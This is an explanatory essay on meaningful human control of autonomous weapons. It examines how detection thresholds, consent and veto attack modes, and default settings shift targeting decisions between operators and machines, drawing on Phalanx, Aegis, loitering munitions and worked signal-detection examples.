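# Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapons: How Sensitivity, Attack Modes and Default Settings Affect Who Decides

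## What is meaningful human control, and which weapon settings affect it?

Meaningful human control requires people to have enough information, time, authority and responsibility over an attack for the decision to be theirs. The debate about it mostly concerns autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty. Most of them accept that people should stay in control, but they agree far less on what a person has to know and do to be in control. The answer depends partly on how somebody configured the weapon before the attack.

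In an invented example, an operator (the person who activates, sets or supervises a weapon in use, as distinct from its developer or the commander) comes on shift at an air defence battery. The previous crew expected a raid, so they turned the sensitivity up until faint and ambiguous radar returns counted as hostile. They also chose a mode in which the battery fires unless someone stops it. She leaves these settings unchanged. Twenty minutes later, the system classifies an approaching aircraft as a target and a ten-second countdown begins. She sees nothing plainly wrong on the screen and lets the countdown run, and the battery fires.

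It is hard to say who decided on that attack. The operator could have stopped it, but she did not pick out the aircraft, and she had ten seconds to find a reason to reject a conclusion she had not reached herself. The earlier crew chose the settings but knew nothing about this aircraft. If they kept the manufacturer's default settings, perhaps nobody in the military chose them.

### Weapons that attack and software that proposes

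The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the standard view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and a UN expert group agreed on similar wording for lethal systems in 2026. The American definition expressly includes weapons whose operator can override them, so the battery in the example is an autonomous weapon even though a person watches it. The definition also covers landmines and missile interceptors that armies have used for decades, which is why Lundgren and Wood think it is too broad for most purposes. The UK's definition was narrower and for years required that an autonomous system be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Critics called that threshold unrealisable. Bode and Watts (2021) recount in *Meaning-less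 Human Control* that a House of Lords committee asked the government to align its definition with those of other countries.

A targeting decision-support system is software that proposes targets to people, who then decide on and carry out the attack. Unlike with an autonomous weapon, a person takes the last step, but this may not change what is attacked. If an analyst receives a hundred proposals in a shift and approves every one after a glance, her side attacks the same objects that an autonomous weapon with the same sensors and software would have attacked, but after a delay and with her name in the log.

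Something similar happens in air defence. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined several cases in which such systems shot down the wrong aircraft. They argue that a rule requiring human approval can turn into a time-limited veto once the system works at machine speed. An operator with no time to form her own view can only object or let the system proceed. Applying their argument to decision-support software is an inference, because the pressure there would come more from the number of proposals and from habit than from a countdown. This habit is called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking or to miss what the machine does not report. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premise that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's indication, without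 awareness of what is going on, is not human control in any substantive sense.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate with Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a British campaign group's paper on UK policy. Ministers had promised Parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as lawful provided the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 concluded that a promise of "human control" alone excluded very little, and asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The group's press release *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) dates the paper to 23 April, when the group hosted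 the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

Article 36 turned "meaningful human control" into a demand, but the phrase was already in use. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, trace an earlier use to Adams's *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), an article in a US Army journal. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, is therefore not quite right to credit Article 36 with coining the phrase.

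The group noted in its paper that no one imagines a fully autonomous weapon operating without a person setting some parameters of its mission, but argued that this alone is not enough. Two months later, in the Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister acknowledged that some defensive systems could run in automatic mode, but offered the reassurance that a person is always involved in setting the parameters. Wood, a philosopher writing on his own, similarly argues that limits and targeting parameters fixed in advance can preserve clear lines of responsibility and control.

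### What control requires

The group Article 36 asked for three things to keep human control meaningful. First, the operator and planners need information about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and later effects in that place. Second, a person has to start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome. One attack may include several objects, but the group held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need a separate, timely assessment of the target and its surroundings.

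The battery fails this test because the operator took no positive action against the aircraft, unless switching the battery on counts as one. Whether it counts depends on what people are supposed to control. UNIDIR's paper lists three answers already in use: the weapon system, its critical functions (roughly, selecting and attacking targets) and the individual attack. Switching the battery on is control over the weapon system, but it is hard to see how it could be control over an attack on an aircraft that nobody had yet seen.

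Later work addresses time and the power to refuse more clearly. UNIDIR suggests that "meaningful" might mean that a person has enough time to intervene, exercise judgement, override or terminate the attack. Bode and Watts want the operator to understand how the system selects targets, where its known weaknesses lie, and what the situation is. She must also be able to scrutinise the machine instead of over-trusting it, and to abort the attack. A stop button is probably not enough for that, because an operator has little authority to refuse if her orders forbid her to press it or if she expects punishment for every missile she lets through.

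Accountability depends on meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a state names the operator as the responsible person without giving her these, holding her responsible may be unfair, and a court may refuse to do so.

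*Human-controllable AI*, a recent review by Liu and Xu (2025), finds that there is still no agreed definition of meaningful human control. In 2014, UNIDIR was not very concerned about the lack of one. The law of war also forbids "unnecessary suffering" without defining it.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply the missing theory by drawing on the philosophy of free will, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had asked what makes an action a person's own. As Liu and Xu summarise the answer, the mechanism that produces the action must recognise and respond to reasons for and against it, and must belong to the person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these requirements into two conditions that any autonomous system has to meet.

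The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that an outcome can always be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. On this account, people must be in a position to understand what the system can really do to have meaningful control, so formal responsibility alone is not enough.

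Neither condition requires a person to press anything at the moment of attack, so the account is more permissive than Article 36's in that respect. It is stricter in another, because pressing the button in time may satisfy neither condition.

The battery shows how settings can break both the tracking and tracing conditions without any malfunction. The earlier crew raised the sensitivity because they expected a raid. The raid never came, so the reason is gone, but the setting remains and the battery still treats doubtful returns as hostile. Its behaviour tracks a reason that no one on duty holds. Tracing may also fail if it requires one person who understood enough of the whole. The earlier crew knew the setting but not the aircraft, the engineers know what the setting does but not the site, and the operator on duty saw the aircraft but may never have looked at the setting.

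### Five levels of control

The roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed a scale that runs from full human choice to none. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a slightly modified version, and Bode and Watts use a very similar one.

| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects nothing | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack |
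| 3 | Selects the target | Must approve before the attack |
| 4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises, and can override or abort |
| 5 | Selects and attacks on mission goals fixed at planning or activation | Nothing further |

The attack mode setting determines what happens after the system declares a target, including a person's role. In consent mode (level 3 in the table), the system attacks only if a person approves. In veto mode (level 4), it attacks unless a person stops it in time.

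Many writers call these arrangements "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", and call level 5 "out of the loop". In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should drop these terms because they are ambiguous and set no threshold for the quality of the person's involvement. For example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop means driving as a whole, but on the loop if it means only keeping speed and distance, though she does the same thing in both cases. The literature supports his point about ambiguity. A weapon that needs approval for each attack is "in the loop" by the Human Rights Watch definition that DiNapoli cites, but "on the loop" in Bode and Watts's scheme.

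Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a policy based on the scale. They would rule out level 5 and normally require a person to choose the target, with or without suggestions from software. States could agree on exceptions. Human approval might be enough for objectives that planners have already located with reasonable certainty, and a human veto might be enough for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles against incoming fire, such as the Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome. Bode and Watts are much less comfortable with the exception for air defence because they think human supervision there has already become a formality. The disagreement shows a weakness of the scale, which ranks a person's formal role but doesn't measure how well they can perform it. An informed operator with time to consider a veto may well have more control than one who approves an attack in two seconds.

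### The legal rules behind the demand

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict. Its rules do not explicitly require meaningful human control, as the advocacy group Article 36 conceded, but three of them require someone or something to make judgements before an attack. Their main written source is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. It also forbids weapons that no one can direct at a specific military objective.

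*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule has no formula for when harm becomes excessive, and Article 36 argued that deciding this takes a moral judgement.

*Precautions* are the feasible steps, including warnings, that attackers must take to minimize harm to civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that attackers can meet this duty without human judgement and supervision, because surroundings change in ways that disrupt automated systems and that a person might notice.

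### Threshold, mode and default

The detection threshold is the amount of evidence the system requires before it declares an object a target. In simplified terms, the software scores each object by its resemblance to a target and declares those above the threshold to be targets. Raising the sensitivity setting lowers the threshold, so the system declares more targets. Some of the extra ones will be valid targets it would otherwise have missed, and some will be false alarms, meaning objects wrongly declared targets. The mix also depends on the base rate, the share of valid targets among all objects the system examines.

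The word "sensitivity" can mislead here. In signal detection theory, a framework used mainly in psychology, it means how well a system can tell targets from other objects, wherever the threshold is set. A safer name for that ability is discriminability, written d′. Turning up the sensitivity dial on a smoke alarm makes it go off at less smoke, whether from a fire or a toaster, but only a better sensor will tell the two apart. Similarly, a commander who hears that the crew has "increased the sensitivity" of a weapon could easily believe that it now distinguishes targets better, when it only needs less evidence to classify an object as a target.

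In consent mode, a false alarm gives the operator one more proposal to examine and reject, but in veto mode it leads to an attack unless she catches it. A setting is aggressive if it permits attack with less confirmation, on more types of target, over a larger area or for longer, so a low threshold and veto mode are both aggressive.

The threshold and the mode each have a default setting, which applies unless someone changes it. Defaults can be cautious or aggressive. For example, UNIDIR raised the idea of a time limit after which a weapon would have to return to a mode that people control directly, but asked whether crews would just switch it back each time the limit ran out.

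Outsiders can rarely look up the settings that fielded weapons use. In 2013 the group Article 36 complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to define the indicators of a valid target, or the time and place in which a weapon may act on them. It also noted that the UK published neither its legal reviews of new weapons nor its rules of engagement. Few documents on the default settings of fielded weapons are public in any country, so most claims about these settings rest on general principles, experiments with civilian automation or press reports.

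## How does an operator supervise a weapon that finds its own targets?

An operator supervises an autonomous weapon partly by watching it and partly through limits that she or someone else set before it started searching. American officers divide an attack into steps, which they call the detect-to-engage sequence or the kill chain. The operator can see, change and stop different things at each step. In ship defence the later steps may all happen within a minute, and some drones may carry them out after losing their radio link.

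### One engagement from planning to review

Suppose a warship will escort merchant vessels past a hostile coast. Before it sails, planners and crew decide which types of target its weapons may attack automatically, in what area and for how long. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, explains that the US military deliberately restricts its autonomous weapons in these ways. Designers code certain classes of target into the recognition software, and the weapon does not attack objects that match none of them. People can still change any of these limits at this stage, but they have not yet seen the objects the weapon will encounter.

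Limiting the area where a weapon can attack can do much to ensure that it strikes only military objectives. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States paper for the Geneva talks, gives the example of a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex, where the whole area is a military objective. Limiting how long the weapon can operate also matters, because even an attack on an authorised target can be "unintended" if circumstances have changed, for instance if the parties have since agreed on a ceasefire.

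The operator then activates the weapon. Work uses this moment to distinguish autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, for which a person chooses the target or a specific group of targets before activation. Before activating either kind, the operator can check the settings and refuse to switch the system on. This is probably the easiest time to prevent an attack.

The next step is detection. When the evidence for an object passes the detection threshold, the system opens a track, a moving symbol with a position, course and speed. The operator can compare the track with other sensors or radio reports, but she cannot examine an object that the system never displays. She can also hide tracks herself by filtering the display, a function Roe lists among the requirements for an older ship-defence system. She may need a filter if there are a hundred tracks on the screen, but the next crew inherits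 it along with the other settings.

The system then classifies the track. In air defence, according to Bode and Watts, the software calculates the object's path and speed, compares them with the approved engagement zones and the flight paths of known aircraft, and on some systems uses identification friend or foe (IFF), which queries an aircraft's transponder. The operators also consult their rules of engagement. They can reject the classification if they have information that the software lacks, or if they know that one of its sources has failed.

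The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg lacked that knowledge in the Red Sea in December 2024. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new watch took over without knowing that the ship's IFF system had malfunctioned, and returning American jets appeared on its screens as unknown contacts. Other data should have shown that they were friendly. The ship fired at two of them within about a minute and hit one, whose crew ejected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

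If there are several targets, the software ranks them by parameters fixed in advance, and this ranking directs the operator's attention. In veto mode the system attacks the target ranked most urgent first, so she has the least time to check it. Where the controls allow it, she can change the order or remove a target from the list.

If the operator is distracted or undecided at the approval step, the attack does not go ahead in consent mode but does in veto mode. Once the attack has begun, she can stop a gun from firing more rounds but cannot recall those already in the air. Whether she can divert a missile or drone depends on its design and its radio link.

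Finally, a person or machine assesses the result. Roe's requirements include automatic assessment of whether the target survived. A wrong assessment can cause a second attack on the same object, which the operator can interrupt. A later review can check whether the settings were right. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, argues that people exercise control most effectively over the whole targeting process. That seems right, but only if the people at the end of the process know what others decided at the beginning.

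### The Phalanx gun

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that protects ships against missiles and aircraft that have got past their other defences. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a public fact file, it performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. It holds 1,550 rounds and fires up to 4,500 a minute, so it can empty its magazine in about 21 seconds of continuous fire. An operator who needs half a minute to understand a mistake may therefore be too late to stop the gun from firing all its rounds.

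As Bode and Watts describe it, Phalanx's automatic mode is a veto mode. But they also quote a British minister who, in a government answer from November 2014, named Phalanx as a system that may acquire its own targets and added that "a human is required to authorise weapons release". That requirement is hard to reconcile with an automatic mode, unless switching the mode on counts as the authorisation.

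The newer Block 1B version has an optical sensor, which the Navy added so that the gun could deal with small fast boats, helicopters and drones as well as missiles. *Last line of defense*, published by the manufacturer RTX, explains that control stations let operators visually track and identify such targets before engagement. This makes sense because a boat may carry fishermen and usually leaves the operator more time to look than a missile does. How closely an operator can supervise the gun can therefore depend on the target.

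### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Aegis is a much larger system that connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as a total weapon system "from detection to kill", whose radar can track more than 100 targets at once. NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys and maintains ships, promotes it as automation that "minimizes operator dependency".

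The crew sets the level of automation in advance with "doctrine statements". *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Navy commander's paper for the Naval War College, describes these as if-then rules that operators enter at a console. The rules sort tracks by category (air, surface or subsurface), position, movement, identity and IFF response. An invented example is "if an unidentified air track is inbound, fast and close, treat it as hostile". Once a track meets the conditions for attack, Aegis is technically able to choose and launch a weapon without human intervention.

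The ship's own operators write these rules before a deployment, using what they know about likely threats in the region. They should update the rules when the ship moves to another region, because a rule that works well in one can work badly in another.

According to Montgomery, however, the Navy does not let Aegis run the whole sequence alone. It deliberately builds in a human break before the attack, partly through the doctrine statements and partly through the Fire Inhibit Switch, a physical, key-operated switch that disables the missile launchers. Aegis therefore normally works in consent mode. Judging human control from NAVSEA's brochure would give the wrong answer, because the brochure describes what the automation can do, while Montgomery describes what crews allowed it to do in 2019.

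Montgomery's interviews with operators suggest two reasons for the break. The operators thought the decision to use lethal force belongs to a person, normally the commanding officer. They also did not trust the system enough, because they did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact, and because coastlines and turbulent air can create false radar contacts or hide real ones. The Navy keeps the radar's error rate secret. On trust, Montgomery cites an interview with one officer, a former air defence instructor, so it is unclear how common this view is.

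Each rule set in advance may be easy to understand, but a track can meet the conditions of several at once. A crew that cannot predict the combined result does not know what it has permitted. If this happens often, it is a problem for control through advance settings. It would matter less in consent mode, where a person can catch a surprising result before the launch.

Montgomery thinks the Navy relies too much on this backstop. She imagines a destroyer off a disputed reef with Aegis set to require permission to fire. The crew notices a salvo of supersonic missiles less than five seconds before impact, and the ship is lost because people react too slowly. The scenario is fictional, but requiring consent does delay the response to a real attack. Work's description suggests a partial answer. Aegis and the Army's similar Patriot system can switch quickly from automatic operation back to human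 control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. A commander can therefore accept more automation when the sky is empty than when it is crowded, provided she knows which it is.

### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air defence forces had a way of adjusting permission to fire long before the current debate. A commander gives units a weapons control status, a standing order that applies until someone changes it. In US and NATO usage there are three:

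- *Weapons hold*: units fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
- *Weapons tight*: units fire only at targets that they have identified as hostile.
- *Weapons free*: units may fire at any target that they have not identified as friendly.

Under weapons tight, the crew needs evidence that an unknown aircraft is hostile before attacking it, but under weapons free, the crew may attack unless it has evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The order therefore works like an attack mode, since it determines what the crew may do once an aircraft is classified. Moving from tight to free also resembles lowering a detection threshold, because less evidence can lead to an attack.

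The order *weapons free* permits a crew to fire but does not require it to. A gunner can still hold back if an unknown aircraft is climbing slowly along an airline route. If programmers turn the order into a rule for an autonomous weapon, the permission becomes an instruction, and the weapon fires at every unknown object within its limits unless someone stops it.

*Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece in The American Mind, argues that autonomous weapons should operate under these same statuses. On this view, a commander who sets an autonomous weapon to weapons free is as responsible for the consequences as she would be with a battery of human-operated interceptors. This is attractive because it names a responsible person and uses an order that officers already understand. But the crews of human-operated interceptors may notice when a commander's broad permission does not fit a particular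 case. An autonomous weapon has no crew to make this second judgement, so a commander should probably be more reluctant to set it to weapons free.

### When supervision ends before the attack

A loitering munition flies over an area until it finds something to attack, and then usually destroys itself with the target. In Work's terms, loitering munitions that choose their own targets are "bounded search weapons", because people limit the area and duration of the search. The American LOCAAS, developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers, could fly out up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack whatever matched its target library.

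LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas and on longer missions. As Work explains, a data link could have let the weapon ask a person for input, but it would also have added cost and a new vulnerability. Pentagon policy requires a weapon that cannot complete its attack in the intended time to give up or seek an operator's input, and a weapon without a link can only give up.

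A link to a weapon in flight can let its operator prevent a mistaken strike. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper by Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, retells an American crew's attack on a suspected Serbian radar in April 1999, during the Kosovo war. The weapons officer steered the bomb remotely, using the picture from an infrared sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no recognisable radar.

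Scharre uses the case to distinguish three roles the officer played. He was an essential operator, because the bomb needed him to reach its target. He was also a moral agent who judged whether the attack was appropriate, and a fail-safe who could stop it when the plan turned out to be wrong. Guidance software can replace him in the first role. If the link then fails 15 seconds before impact, nobody can perform the other two.

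Designers have a strong reason to accept this loss, since an enemy can jam a radio link or use it to find the operator. With a drone that has final-approach autonomy, the operator might mark a vehicle on her video screen. The software then follows the vehicle's image and steers the drone into it, even if the link breaks. Until the link breaks, she can choose another target or turn the drone away. Afterwards, she cannot see whether a bus has stopped beside the vehicle or the software has started to follow a different one. She may also need a second drone to find out what the first one hit.

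Two designs can look identical in flight. In the first, a person has picked the individual vehicle and the software only completes the approach. The Pentagon would call this semi-autonomous, and the technique is old. Work dates the combat debut of a self-guided heat-seeking missile to 1958. In the second, the drone loses its link and then searches for a vehicle of an approved type, which makes it an autonomous weapon. By the definition in CNAS (2015), the operator is "out of the loop" in the last seconds of both because she can no longer intervene, even though a person chose the target only in the first.

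### Fielded and claimed autonomy in Ukraine

This distinction matters for claims about Ukraine. In a law journal article, Heller (2023) states that both sides have used weapons with a fully autonomous mode. His examples are Russia's Lancet, which circles a predetermined area and then attacks a preselected target without human intervention, and Ukraine's Punisher, which can attack without human intervention when it works with a smaller reconnaissance drone.

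The label "fully autonomous" suggests more than these descriptions support. Both drones have been used in the war, but the descriptions do not establish that either selected its own targets. If a person preselected the Lancet's target, the drone carried out an attack which that person had chosen. The Punisher is described as able to attack without intervention, but this does not show that it has selected its own target in combat. We also cannot tell from a 2023 article what the two armies field in 2026.

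Videos of successful attacks would not establish whether a drone found its own target. A drone that hits a tank may have had a remote pilot until impact, may have followed an image that an operator marked, or may have found the tank alone, and the footage can look the same in each case. Manufacturers have a commercial interest in advertising autonomy, and armies have reasons to exaggerate or hide it. Better evidence would be a record of who or what selected the target and when the operator's link to the drone ended, or an examination of the software in a recovered drone.

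### Time and the number of weapons

Recent missile attacks give a rough idea of how much time there is to defend a ship. On 30 January 2024, a Phalanx gun on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile about a mile from the ship. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, gives the likely speed of such missiles as around 1,100 kilometres an hour (roughly 300 metres a second), which would put the missile about five seconds away. American destroyers had previously intercepted these missiles at eight miles or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, which leaves about 40 seconds. A missile at three times the speed of sound, as in Montgomery's scenario, would cover the same eight miles in about 13 seconds.

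These figures are the time left until impact when the defence succeeded, so the crew had to decide earlier. A crew whose first attempt fails at eight miles may have time for a second decision, but at one mile it hardly has time to notice the failure. An official quoted in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) declined to explain why the crew had to use its last line of defence.

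An operator can sometimes exercise good control with only a few seconds to decide. The officer over Serbia made a good decision with three seconds left, but he was steering a single bomb, knew what he was looking for and had been watching the picture. A ship's operator may have to notice a track, understand it and judge it in the same few seconds. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that an operator without at least a few seconds to process what she sees can become a rubber stamp. It calls for a minimum time but would exempt time-critical defensive systems, which leave her the least time.

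Supervising several weapons divides this time further. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, 2001) includes a diagram with one workstation for a sensor supervisor and one for a weapons supervisor, connected to several sensors, a Phalanx gun, a missile system and electronic countermeasures. The older requirements in Roe's article cover up to three launch systems for each of two missile types. One or two people may therefore oversee several weapons, but we cannot tell from such layouts how many decisions reach them at once.

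If an operator supervises *n* weapons and each presents a new target every *T* seconds on average, she has at most *T/n* seconds per target. In a hypothetical case with ten drones that each propose a target every five minutes, she has 30 seconds per target, and less when several proposals arrive together. If a proper check took a minute, she could supervise only five drones, even under perfect conditions. A ratio of weapons to operators therefore means little without the rate of targets and the time each check takes.

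| | Phalanx in automatic mode | Aegis with the human break | Drone that finishes without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target? | The system | The system proposes, a person approves | A person before the link ends, or the drone |
| What happens if the operator does nothing? | The gun fires | The ship holds its fire | The drone attacks |
| How long can she intervene? | Seconds, until the gun stops firing | Seconds or minutes before the launch | Until the link ends |
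| What limits the number of weapons she can supervise? | How many targets arrive at once | How many approvals she can consider | Nobody supervises the final approach, so only the launches |

### What is known about the screens and controls

The operator depends on what her equipment shows her. Puscas (2022) explains in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for UNIDIR, that an interface lets people monitor a system, change its settings and override it. It is also a remote operator's only sensory connection to the weapon. If the screen goes blank, a drone operator has no other view, though a ship's crew can sometimes look out at the sea.

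Public sources describe these interfaces only in outline. Phalanx has control stations, which show a camera picture on the newer version. Aegis has consoles for doctrine statements and a keyed switch for the launchers. The American paper for the Geneva talks adds general requirements from Pentagon policy. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give traceable feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These are goals for designers and do not show what a particular screen looks like.

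Much less is public about the details that would help to judge supervision, such as whether the operator can see the current detection threshold, the doctrine statement that led to a classification, and how uncertain that classification is. Supervision also depends on whether a new watch is warned about settings the previous watch changed, and whether a drone operator learns before the link ends that her drone will continue without it.

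## What happens when detection sensitivity and attack mode are turned up?

When a crew turns up a weapon's sensitivity and valid targets are rare, there can be many times more false alarms than valid targets, and the operator has less time to examine each declared target. The attack mode determines what happens to the ones she doesn't have time to examine.

Signal detection theory makes it possible to estimate how large these effects are. Engineers developed it for electronic signals in the 1940s and 1950s, and psychologists and doctors later adopted it.

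### Overlapping scores

In practice, the software's scores for valid targets overlap with its scores for other objects, because a half-hidden tank may score low and a tractor with a long boom may score high. The system will therefore make some mistakes wherever the crew sets the threshold. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure. Healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 and eyes with glaucoma between 10 and 50, so a doctor who measures 25 cannot be sure whether the eye has glaucoma.

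A valid target that scores above the threshold is a hit, and one that scores below it is a miss. Any other object above the threshold is a false alarm. The hit rate *h* is the share of valid targets that the system declares, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of all other objects that it declares. Both rates rise when the crew lowers the threshold.

Discriminability, or d′, is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the groups overlap completely and the score is useless. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give a formula for calculating it from test results:

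d′ = z(*h*) − z(*f*)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Testers need both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, because if a manufacturer reports only that the hit rate rose from 69% to 93%, testers can't tell whether it built a better sensor or just lowered the threshold.

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), programmed a cockpit alert with two thresholds. Of 80 aircraft in a simulation, 46 were on course for a conflict with the pilot's own. At the higher threshold, the alert caught 36 of these and gave 10 false alarms. At the lower threshold, it caught 42 and gave 16 false alarms. The hit rate rose from 78% to 91%, while d′ hardly changed (from about 1.3 to 1.4).

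The change caught six more conflicts and added only six more false alarms because more than half of the aircraft in this simulation were real conflicts. If only 20 aircraft in 1,000 had been, the same change would have caught about three more conflicts and added more than 170 false alarms.

### How many declared targets are valid?

When a symbol on her screen turns red, the operator needs to know how likely that object is to be a valid target. She cannot work this out from the hit rate alone, because the probability also depends on the false-alarm rate and the base rate *p*.

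Out of *N* objects, *Np* are valid, and the system declares *hNp* of them. The other *N*(1 − *p*) are not valid, and it declares *fN*(1 − *p*) of those. Dividing the valid declarations by all declarations, *N* cancels out:

share of declared targets that are valid = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

This is an application of Bayes' rule, and engineers call the result precision. When *p* is small, false alarms outnumber correct ones even at a low false-alarm rate, because that rate applies to so many objects. Swets and colleagues cite the extreme case of a plastic-explosives detector that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered for luggage. Its hit rate was 95% and its false-alarm rate 5%, but by one calculation it would raise 5 million false alarms for each real bomb. That ratio implies roughly one bomb in 95 million bags.

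Almost every alarm can therefore be false even when the false-alarm rate is 5%. A commander who hears "5% false alarms" could easily think that 95% of the alarms are right. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note that often only a small proportion of a detector's warnings are true, even if it discriminates very well and has a very strict threshold.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A system examines 1,000 objects an hour, of which 20 are valid targets, so the base rate is 2%. It gives each object a score. The scores average 2 for valid targets and 0 for other objects, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so d′ is 2. One operator examines every object the system declares a target.

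| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Declared targets per hour | Of which valid | Share valid | Seconds for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 12 | 6 | 50% | 294 |
| 1.5 | 69% | 6.7% | 79 | 14 | 17% | 45 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 321 | 19 | 6% | 11 |

Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 increases the number of valid targets found from 14 to 19, but it also increases false alarms from about 65 to 302. A better sensor, with a d′ of 3, would find 19 valid targets with the threshold still at 1.5, and false alarms would stay at about 65.

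The threshold also changes how strong a declaration is as evidence. A declaration multiplies the odds that an object is valid by the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate. This ratio is about 50 at the strictest threshold, 10 at the middle one and 3 at the lowest. The red symbol may look the same in all three cases, so an operator who does not know the current threshold cannot tell whether the symbol is strong or weak evidence.

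### Adding the attack mode

Suppose a proper check takes 30 seconds and is always correct, so the operator can check 120 objects an hour. She checks them in no particular order. At the two stricter thresholds she can check everything, so the attack mode makes no difference. At the lowest threshold she checks 120 of the 321 declared targets and leaves 201 unchecked.

Of these 201, about 12 were valid targets and about 189 were not. All of them lapse without an attack in consent mode, whereas the system attacks them all in veto mode.

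| Threshold | Unchecked | Consent mode: valid targets attacked | Consent mode: wrong attacks | Veto mode: valid targets attacked | Veto mode: wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 7 | 0 | 19 | 189 |

In consent mode, turning the sensitivity to its highest setting halves the number of valid targets attacked, from 14 to 7. The system finds more valid targets, but they are held in a queue full of false alarms. A commander who only wants to hit more targets would have a reason to switch to veto mode, which would raise the number of valid targets attacked from 7 to 19, with 189 wrong attacks.

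The combination also changes who decides. In veto mode at the lowest threshold, the system carries out 208 attacks in the hour. The operator examines 7 of those objects and lets the attacks go ahead, but no person examines the other 201. A record of the shift could still truthfully describe her as busy and in control of the weapon, because she had a working stop button the whole time and stopped 113 other attacks.

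How much control a person has depends on both settings. In veto mode, the operator has enough time on average to examine everything before an attack when the threshold is 1.5, but not when it is 0.5. Someone who reviews only the attack mode would miss this difference.

### What the example assumes

Perfect checks by the operator are the most generous assumption. If the operator wrongly accepts one false alarm in 20 and wrongly rejects one valid target in 20, even consent mode produces about six wrong attacks and seven attacks on valid targets at the lowest threshold. At the middle threshold, it produces about three wrong attacks and 13 on valid targets. How people respond to a stream of false alarms has to be tested in experiments, but some will probably check faster and less carefully as the queue grows.

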